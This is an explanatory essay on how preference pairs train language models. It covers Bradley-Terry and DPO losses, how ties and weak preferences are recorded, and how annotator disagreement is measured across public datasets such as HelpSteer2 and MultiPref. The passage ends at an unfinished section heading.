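# How much of preference training data tests hard tradeoffs

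## What a preference pair teaches, and what makes one hard

Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text in a very large collection of documents. They then turn it into an assistant through a second round of training, called post-training. Much of post-training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the judge chose. Researchers and companies have published datasets of these pairs, ranging from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand.

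Whether preference training can align models with human values, as people often say it does, depends on what the pairs contain. A pair that sets a correct sum against an incorrect one teaches arithmetic, while one that sets an honest answer against a comforting one could teach values if the labels consistently favor one kind of answer. We must define "hard" and "difficult" before counting how many pairs of each kind the public datasets hold, because researchers use these words for several largely unrelated things.

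### From a label to a trained model

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as the average over all examples of

−log π_θ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the example response, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ produces y in response to x. The loss shrinks as the example becomes more probable. Each prompt has only one response, so the data contain no worse answer to compare it with.

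Preference pairs fill that gap. In the standard procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and ask people which they prefer. The answers differ because sampling is partly random. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this during live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the chosen one.

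Raters also used the interface to record how strong their preference was. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that Anthropic's scale had eight points and no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Other scales have a midpoint for "about the same". Almost everyone then reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected. Bai and colleagues did too, dropping comparisons with the weakest available preference and giving all the others equal weight.

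To learn from such labels one needs a link between choices and numbers. The usual link is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score, its reward, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that a judge picks response A over response B is P = σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, while a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. If a share p of judges picks A, the implied difference in scores is log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change P, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

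A reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer, learns to produce this score. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. The difference in the brackets is the margin. It depends on which model does the scoring, so two reward models can give the same pair quite different margins. The trained reward model then scores new responses from the SFT model, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original SFT model.

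Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known best solution: multiply the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where β sets the weight of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r expresses the reward through probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over all pairs:

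−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (w for winner), and y_l is the rejected one (l for loser). π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. Each fraction measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. β is positive, and a larger value keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The expression inside σ is the implicit reward gap, DPO's counterpart to a reward model's margin.

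At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen response twice as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one half as probable. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

### Kinds of pair

Neither formula has a term for what a pair is about, so we need separate terms to describe its content. In a *trivial pair*, nearly everyone would prefer the same response, usually because the other is wrong, broken or off topic. For example, a user asks for 15% of 80, and one response gives 12 while the other gives 95. In a *near-tie*, people have little preference between the responses. For example, a user wants a name for a grey kitten, and the responses offer "Smoky" and "Pebble".

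A *contested pair* is one in which a substantial share of people clearly prefers each response. For example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and one response is a numbered list under headings while the other gives the same advice in a short paragraph. Some readers firmly want the list, and others would be annoyed by the clutter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined real disagreements between annotators and traced most of them to differences like this one or to prompts that left the task unclear. In one case, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split over the length of the two replies, which were 356 and 53 words long.

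A *hard tradeoff* is a pair in which each response serves a value that the other gives up, and thoughtful people hesitate or disagree about which is better. For example, a user writes that their father, who has advanced dementia, keeps asking where his wife is, and that she died last year. One response advises gently telling him the truth each time he asks. The other advises saying that she is away, to spare him hearing the news again as if for the first time. The choice is between honesty and kindness, and more facts about dementia would not quite settle it.

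Two more terms describe the responses or the goals, not how people would vote. A *value contrast* is a difference in the values two responses express, rather than in their style, length or correctness. For example, a user is deciding whether to accept a promotion in a distant city. One response stresses ambition and independence, while the other, equally long and well written, stresses duty to ageing parents.

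Replies to an uncontroversial prompt can still differ in the values they express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where one reply appeals to the user's faith and the other offers secular comfort. They also point out that if the model never samples the religious reply, the labels can't be used to find out who would have wanted it. A value-laden prompt, meanwhile, may not produce a value contrast. Bhatia and colleagues class "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as value-laden because it asks for a judgement about what ought to happen, but two cautious summaries of both sides would express much the same values.

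An *objective conflict* is a pair whose label reverses depending on which of two stated goals is used to judge it. For example, suppose a user asks which household products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and in what amounts. One response lists quantities, and the other declines and explains how to store cleaning products safely. Someone judging only helpfulness might choose the list, while someone judging harmlessness would choose the refusal. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected the two judgements separately in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, so these conflicts are visible in the labels.

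An objective conflict can be easy to resolve, so counting every one as a hard tradeoff would overcount. In the gas example, either choice loses something, but most people asked which response is better overall would pick the refusal without much thought. Whether the responses differ in values and whether people agree on which is better are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Nearly everyone prefers the same response | Each response has many firm supporters |
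|---|---|---|
| The responses differ in values | Settled tradeoff: quantities for a poisonous gas, or a refusal with storage advice | Hard tradeoff: the truth for a father with dementia, or a comforting story |
| The responses do not differ in values | Trivial pair: 12 or 95 as 15% of 80 | Contested over form: a list or a paragraph about a wine stain |

This table leaves out near-ties because its columns cover only pairs on which people have a clear preference. It also has no column for pairs on which everyone hesitates, though the definition of a hard tradeoff allows for them. Both omissions matter when we consider the pairs' labels.

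### Why indifference and conflict look the same

Suppose 100 people label the kitten names. None of them cares which name wins, so they choose more or less at random, and each name gets 50 votes. The implied difference in reward is log(0.5 / 0.5), which is 0.

Now suppose that 100 people label the dementia pair, and fifty of them believe strongly in telling the truth. If each person had a private reward scale, these fifty would put the truthful response ahead by 4, and they would choose it 98% of the time. The other fifty feel just as strongly the other way and choose it 2% of the time. The truthful response can then expect 49 votes from the first group and 1 from the second, or 50 out of 100, so the implied difference is again 0. Any other difference fits these labels worse. The average loss per label is 0.69 at a difference of 0 and 0.81 at a difference of 1, whichever response is ahead.

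More labels of the same kind would not help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training targets one quantity, the probability that one response beats the other for a given prompt. When the scores cannot reproduce all these probabilities exactly, training produces the closest approximation it can. How strongly voters feel matters only if it changes how often each response wins, and it cancels out when voters with strong feelings on both sides split evenly.

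Uneven splits are ambiguous in the same way. A vote of 70 to 30 implies a difference of 0.85, whether it comes from 100 people who all lean mildly towards A, 70 firm supporters of A and 30 firm opponents, or 40 people who insist on A and 60 who choose at random.

Adding a compromise to the choices does not separate the cases either. Say a third response advises the user to answer the father's question by talking about happy memories of his wife, and both camps rank it second. The truth-tellers prefer it to the comforting story, the comforters prefer it to the plain truth, and every two-way comparison among the three responses splits 50 to 50. All three get equal scores, although the compromise is the only one nobody ranks last.

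A reward difference of zero does no harm for the kitten names, since either name will do, but for the dementia question it leaves the outcome to the model's earlier training. Rafailov and colleagues start from an optimal solution that multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so equal rewards leave the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. If the SFT model gave the truthful answer nine times as often as the comforting one, the ideal result of training would keep that nine-to-one ratio, even though half the judges strongly objected.

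In practice, many datasets hold only one label per pair, so a pair that would split a hundred people is recorded as a plain win for one response. When a pair has several labels, developers commonly keep only the majority vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way favour one response about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree.

Recording the strength of each preference, or allowing ties, separates the kitten names from the dementia pair as long as the judges have made up their minds. It works less well when they are torn. Someone who sees great merit in both answers about the father may well click "about the same", and so would someone with no interest in kitten names. We could tell these judges apart by reading their written reasons or the two responses themselves.

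### Hard prompts, wrong labels and pairs a model has not learned

The word "difficult" also covers three problems that need not involve any conflict of values. One is that a prompt may demand a lot of skill or set many requirements at once. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate the complexity of candidate prompts on a five-point scale, and sampled the top level at twice the rate of the others. But a hard prompt can produce a pair that is easy to judge. If one response to a request for a long proof is correct and the other stops halfway, anyone able to follow the proof will choose the correct one. The dementia question is hard to judge even though it is two sentences long and requires no technical knowledge.

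A label may also be a mistake that the judge would take back after checking. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but found that the workers still often preferred responses with broken web links. If a second worker tested the links and chose the other response, the pair would look contested in the data, even though the two workers would agree once both had checked the links.

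Finally, a pair may be easy for informed people and hard for a particular model. Bai and colleagues describe a test question about how US presidential elections work. The better response admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The worse one is fluent and detailed but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270. The total is 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The researchers' reward models scored the worse response much higher, so a search for pairs with small margins would have missed this pair. They suspected that the models failed because people had written both responses, whereas the training pairs contained only text from language models.

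### The datasets

Eight public sources of preference data supply most of the evidence on how often each kind of pair occurs. Several appeared in the examples above: HH-RLHF is the collection of Bai and colleagues, Community Alignment is that of Zhang, Milli and colleagues, and MultiPref is one of the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 instead of human judges to score four responses to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Users of the dataset form pairs by matching a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

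PRISM goes furthest in using prompts to elicit disagreement. In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked.

LMArena is a public website for comparing models. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site under its original name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) recounts how it grew into LMArena, and by 2026 it was called Arena.

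| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, some of them trying to provoke harm | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Six public instruction datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
| LMArena | Visitors to the website | Two models that the platform selects | The same visitors | Chiang and colleagues |
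| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users who shared their conversations | Mostly Nvidia models, a few human writers | About 1,000 annotators in the US, at least three per response | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Mostly real chatbot users | Language models | 189 annotators, four per pair | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mostly language models | Models of the Llama family | Human annotators together with AI | Ji and colleagues |
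| PRISM | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | 21 models | The same participants | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Multi-turn conversations in several languages | Language models with instructions to vary the values | Annotators in five countries | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |

These designs limit what anyone can learn from the labels. In HH-RLHF, LMArena and PRISM, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses, so each conversation records one person's opinion, and disagreement between people can only show up across many similar prompts. UltraFeedback cannot show disagreement between people at all.

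Several annotators rated each response in HelpSteer2, but Wang and colleagues removed the samples with the widest disagreement before publication. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual scores only later. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators labelled the same responses for about 2,600 prompts, and many explained their choices in writing. MultiPref comes closest to separating indifference from conflict by its labels alone, because four people judged every pair and each could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant.

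## Counting ties and weak preferences in the recorded labels

The easiest way to look for near-ties is to count them in the existing labels, which takes a few lines of code and no new annotators. Some datasets let judges declare a tie, some grade the strength of each preference, and others score each response separately, so two responses can get the same score. The totals are harder to interpret because a tie means something different in each kind of label.

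### What counts as a tie

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, counted ties in three collections. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which make six pairs per prompt and about 383,000 pairs in total. GPT-4 gave both responses the same overall score in 17.0% of these pairs. Ties make up 12.1% of UltraFeedback Binarized, a widely used subset in which every pair has a chosen and a rejected response, and 29.4% of a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena.

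Chatbot Arena records a tie when a visitor declines to pick a winner, whereas a pair in UltraFeedback counts as tied if the weighted totals of GPT-4's ratings are equal.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), shows how much the two definitions can differ on the same pairs. Annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, then compared the two responses directly. By the published shares, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings and 22% had no winner in the direct comparison, but only about 15% met both conditions. Among the pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent winner. UltraFeedback's totals have finer steps than a five-point scale, so the fraction may differ there, but some of its 17.0% of tied pairs would probably show a preference if someone compared the responses side by side.

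An AI judge asked for a direct verdict can record far fewer ties than human voters do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses to arena users' questions and called only 4.25% of them ties, even though the tie option covered cases where both responses were poor. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of human votes were draws in each of three arena datasets, which cover text chat, web search and questions about images. A low tie share in AI-labelled data may therefore reflect how the judge assigns labels more than how much the responses differ.

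### How strong the preferences are

HelpSteer2-Preference records how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. They rated it "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and the dataset stores these ratings as numbers from −3 to 3, with no 0. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call them equally good. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left that option out to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at small differences.

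Three to five people labelled each pair. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, removed the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. The overall preference can still be 0, but with three labels this happens only when two people slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. These pairs are good candidates for near-ties, but the researchers excluded them from training as too uncertain.

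*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger successor that uses the same scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released 40,476 pairs, including those with an overall preference of 0, but they too left those pairs out when training reward models. Some prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023, and some from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection.

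| Pairs | Number | Prompts | Labelling company | Overall preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | One peak at 0: 22% no preference, 33% slightly better, 45% better or much better |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | Two peaks, near "better" in each direction |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | Two peaks, near "better" in each direction |
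| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Two peaks, near "better" in each direction |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | One peak near 0 |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why the multilingual labels are weaker. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements, or the older ShareGPT prompts may be easy enough that models differ less on them. Neither reason fits every row of the table. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, which has a single peak at 0, and the code prompts came from ShareGPT but produced two peaks. The share of weak preferences still seems to depend partly on who labels the data and how they are trained, so comparing it across datasets is risky.

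Weak grades also carry less information. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons on a four-grade scale whose lowest grade was "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, then measured how often each agreed with the annotators on pairs not used in training.

| Grade | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
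|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the labels in the lowest grade are close to noise, but they contain some information, because no model could be expected to beat 50% if every one of them were a coin flip. The last row also limits how common the strong grades can have been. If 64.5% is a plain average over the safety pairs, at least 56% of them must have had one of the two lowest grades, because a larger share of strong preferences would have raised the average.

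### What happens when judges cannot declare a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, but the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it in 1967. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply their version to language models. It adds one number, θ, which is at least 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B − log θ)

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A − log θ)

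P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred to B) − P(B preferred to A)

Response A must lead by log θ to have an even chance of an outright win, so a larger θ means more ties. When θ is 1, log θ is zero, ties never happen, and the model reduces to the original.

Suppose that θ is 2 and 1,000 people compare two summaries of a news article. If the summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that a third of the people will choose each one and a third will call a tie. If summary A's score is higher by 1, it predicts 576 votes for A, 155 for B and 269 ties.

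Without a tie button, Liu and colleagues assume that people who would have called a tie pick at random, so about half of the 269 go each way. That gives 710 recorded votes for A and 290 for B, and nearly half of B's votes come from people who had no preference. A reward model fitted to these votes with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula learns a difference of log(710 / 290), or 0.90, when the true difference is 1.

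Dropping the ties causes an error in the other direction, making opinion look more one-sided than it is. With only the 576 and 155 decisive votes, the learned difference is log(576 / 155), or 1.31, and the dataset no longer shows that 269 people were indifferent.

Liu and colleagues proved a general formula for the forced-choice error. If Δ is the true difference, the learned difference is

Δ + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) )

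The second term always pulls the result towards zero. For small differences, the fraction lost is the square of the tie rate between equally good responses. If a third of people would call such a pair a tie, forced choice shrinks the measured difference by about a ninth, and if two thirds would, by four ninths.

The assumption of random picks may not hold, because someone who would have clicked "tie" may lean slightly one way, and a forced choice would then record a real but faint preference. The HelpSteer2-Preference labels suggest that a response's position on the screen may matter too. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of all pairs and the first in 14.8%, a split of about 56 to 44. Among stronger preferences, the split was only about 52 to 48. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that better models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that people may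 favour what they read last. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because order should matter most when annotators see little difference between the responses.

### What binarization removes

Developers usually binarize their labels before training, reducing scores or grades to a winner and a loser. In an example Guo and colleagues give from UltraFeedback Binarized, the question is what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses explain that she was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5. The dataset still marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Apart from wording, the only difference is that the chosen response adds "Confidence: 95%".

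DPO treats this pair like any other. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, scaled by β × σ(−gap), where the gap is the implicit reward gap. This factor is always positive, so the model keeps moving towards the confidence figure even though there was no reason for the label. Guo and colleagues instead propose a loss based on the tie-aware model. For a tied pair, this loss doesn't change the model when the gap is zero, and otherwise pushes the gap back towards zero.

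Binarized ties seem to lower accuracy only modestly in their experiments. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on 1,500 pairs with a clear winner. Accuracy was 76.4% with no ties in the training data and 75.0% when ties made up 20% of the pairs. Some of that gap may be chance, and some may come from training on fewer clear pairs, because the total stayed at 20,000.

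Binarization also discards how strong a preference is when there is a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on identical pairs with and without grades for preference strength. Multiplying each pair's loss by its grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%. They also tested Meta's method from *Llama 2*, which requires a larger margin between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger, and found no overall gain. The benefit of keeping the grades therefore depends on how training uses them.

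### Close contests between models

If ties mark pairs of similar quality, they should be more common when the two models are evenly matched. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tested this on Chatbot Arena. Lee's margin, unlike a difference in reward scores, compares two models over many prompts. It equals the distance between 50% and one model's share of the decisive votes, so a 60-to-40 result has a margin of 0.1.

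Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among pairs with margins of at most 0.1, and the correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575. Only six of the 34 model pairs in Lee's main analysis had margins that small, so the 21.1% is probably based on very few pairs. The overall median is also far below the 29.4% that Guo and colleagues found on the same site, possibly because some counts include "both are bad" votes as ties and others leave them out.

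Across 106,000 text conversations, Tang and colleagues found that draws were about equally common whether the two models had close or distant ratings, and only slightly rarer in the tenth of cases with the largest gaps. The prompt mattered more. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Many ties may come from questions that both models answered correctly.

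The two findings can both be true, because two models can be evenly matched overall even when people clearly prefer one response in each pair. If one model won every coding question and the other won every request for a poem, their overall margin could be zero without a single near-tie. Almost every prompt in Lee's data appears only once for a given pair of models, so the margins cannot show how people would split over any particular pair of responses.

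### Indifference or conflict

Tie counts are even less informative about values. When people firmly disagree about a question like the one about the father with dementia, the arena records each vote as an ordinary win. Tang and colleagues found fewer ties on the most subjective prompts, so a search limited to ties could miss many contested pairs.

HelpSteer2-Preference has the opposite problem, since its cleaning rules remove or hide strong conflicts. If two annotators label one response "much better" and two say the same of the other, the pair is among the 10% removed because their closest three labels were too far apart. If the split is three to one, the fourth label is dropped as an outlier and the pair is recorded as a strong preference. The remaining zeros come from mild disagreement, but even then some annotators could have felt torn between two values and settled for "slightly better".

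## Measuring disagreement between annotators

Finding contested pairs requires individual votes, because a merged label doesn't show who dissented. Researchers usually summarise these votes with a vote share, an entropy or a weighted kappa. None of these measures reliably separates indifference from conflict, and most datasets have too few votes per pair for precise estimates.

### Vote share, entropy and weighted kappa

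Suppose four people grade five of the pairs from earlier examples. A grade of 2 means the first response is significantly better, 1 means it is slightly better, and 0 means the two are tied. Negative grades favour the second response in the same way.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Majority share | Entropy, three outcomes | Entropy, five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80: 12 or 95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
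| Kitten: Smoky or Pebble | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wine stain: list or paragraph | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Dementia: truth or comforting story | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Poisonous gas: quantities or refusal | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The majority share is the fraction of votes for the more popular response, counting each tie as half a vote for each response. It runs from 50% for an even split to 100% for a unanimous panel. The kitten names and the dementia pair both get 50%.

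Entropy measures how widely the votes are spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of votes for answer k, and the sum runs over all answers that received a vote. If everyone gives the same answer, H is 0. With three possible outcomes (a win for either response, or a tie), the kitten names have shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, which gives 1.5 bits. The dementia pair has two shares of ½, which gives 1 bit, so the less important pair has the higher entropy. Using all five grades doesn't help, because the formula ignores how far apart the grades are. The wine stain rises to 2 bits because all four people gave different grades, while the dementia pair stays at 1 bit even though every vote on it is strong.

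Weighted kappa does take account of distance, but it describes how well two raters agree across a whole dataset, not on a single pair. The quadratic version is

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared difference between the two raters' grades for the same pair. D_chance is the average squared difference after matching every grade from one rater with every grade from the other, whichever pairs they belong to. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben differ by 3 on the wine stain, by 4 on the dementia pair and not at all on the rest, so D_observed is (9 + 16) / 5, or 5. D_chance is 6.76, and kappa is 0.26. If Ben had slightly preferred the list instead of the paragraph, kappa would be 0.44, even though he and Ana would still be at opposite extremes on the dementia pair.

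A high kappa may mean that annotators agreed, or that someone removed the cases where they didn't. When Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness ratings began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they and their vendor clarified the guidelines, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and discarded outlying ratings. Removing the samples that still showed wide disagreement raised it to 0.791, by which point they had discarded about half of the annotations.

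### What a small panel can miss

Suppose 90% of people would choose the refusal in the poisonous gas example. Four people picked at random will all vote the same way with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66%, so they will split 34% of the time. If a pair instead divides the population exactly in half, four people will still all agree on it with probability 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%.

Adding raters helps only if the rule for labeling a pair as contested also changes, because with a large enough panel, almost every pair has at least one dissenter. The table compares a rule that flags any split with one that requires at least 30% of votes on each side.

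| Raters | Any split: 90/10 pair flagged | Any split: 50/50 pair flagged | 30% on each side: 90/10 pair flagged | 30% on each side: 50/50 pair flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 87.5% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.8% | 7% | 89% |
| 25 | 93% | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 96% |

These errors can badly distort a count. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs divide the population 90 to 10 and the other 100 divide it evenly. Panels of four would split on about 309 of the first group and 88 of the second. Someone counting split panels would report that 40% of the dataset is contested when the true figure is 10%.

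*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that most annotation projects still use three to five raters. It cites earlier work in which more than ten raters per item were enough to capture the full spread of answers. The paper's simulations resampled ratings from three datasets, including DICES, in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations for safety. The task was to distinguish a faithful copy of the human ratings from one with 30% of its answers scrambled. Metrics that compared average distributions of answers needed about 1,000 ratings in total if 40 to 100 people rated each conversation, while most metrics that used only the most popular answer needed 2,500 to 5,000.

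Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring who gave each rating makes results look more certain than they are, because one person's habits affect many items. This matters for MultiPref, where 189 people supplied four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs, so the roughly 40,000 labels are not independent.

### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* is the most thorough study of disagreement in general preference data. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and they call a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had a significant preference. In the table above, the pairs about the wine stain, dementia and poisonous gas would qualify, but the pair about kitten names would not.

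| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What they recorded | A direct comparison of the two responses | A helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| Significant preference | "Significantly better" | Scores at least 2 apart |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

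The HelpSteer2 figures include the high-disagreement samples missing from the usual release, while the kappa of 0.791 above comes from the cleaned version. That kappa also measures agreement on helpfulness scores for individual responses, but the 0.389 figure measures agreement on which of two responses is preferred.

MultiPref's diverging share of 39% is close to what panels of four would produce in the imaginary dataset where only a tenth of pairs truly divide people. The match is partly luck, because MultiPref has ties and grades and the imaginary dataset doesn't. Still, the diverging share clearly doesn't measure how many pairs are contested. It includes pairs on which three people strongly agreed and a fourth leaned slightly the other way.

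Pairs with significant preferences in both directions are better candidates for hard tradeoffs, but their reported shares, 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, are imprecise. Among the pairs that Zhang and colleagues held out for testing, the order reverses, with 74 of 500 (15%) in MultiPref and 69 of 576 (12%) in HelpSteer2. Between a tenth and a sixth seems a fair estimate for both datasets. Two strong opposing votes out of four could also easily occur by chance.

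*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger panel on a narrower set of prompts, collecting 25 votes on each of 500 response pairs. The 50 prompts were real chatbot queries with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Vote entropy was high for most pairs, and some had nearly equal support for every option. With 25 votes per pair, such splits are unlikely to be sampling noise.

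It is harder to tell whether these disagreements reflect conflict. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement as 1 minus the majority share, counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. If all 25 annotators call a pair a tie, the majority share is 50% and the measured disagreement is at its maximum, even though everyone agrees. Near-ties may be common here, because the same study found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were variations on time as a river.

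### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
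| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. The samples were small. If 19 of 50 pairs involve verbosity, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%, and if none of the 50 involve safety refusals, the true share could still be up to about 7%. The three readers agreed only moderately, with an unweighted kappa of just under 0.6.

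Even so, the gap between 16% and 0% for safety refusals probably reflects a real difference in the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour. In one MultiPref example, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other replies that physical discipline is not acceptable. HelpSteer2 took most of its prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. A dataset built from everyday requests can therefore have plenty of disagreement but hardly any about safety.

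Disagreement between annotators can narrow the search for hard tradeoffs, but someone still has to read the responses, because most of the causes in the table concern form or interpretation.

### What reward models learn from split votes

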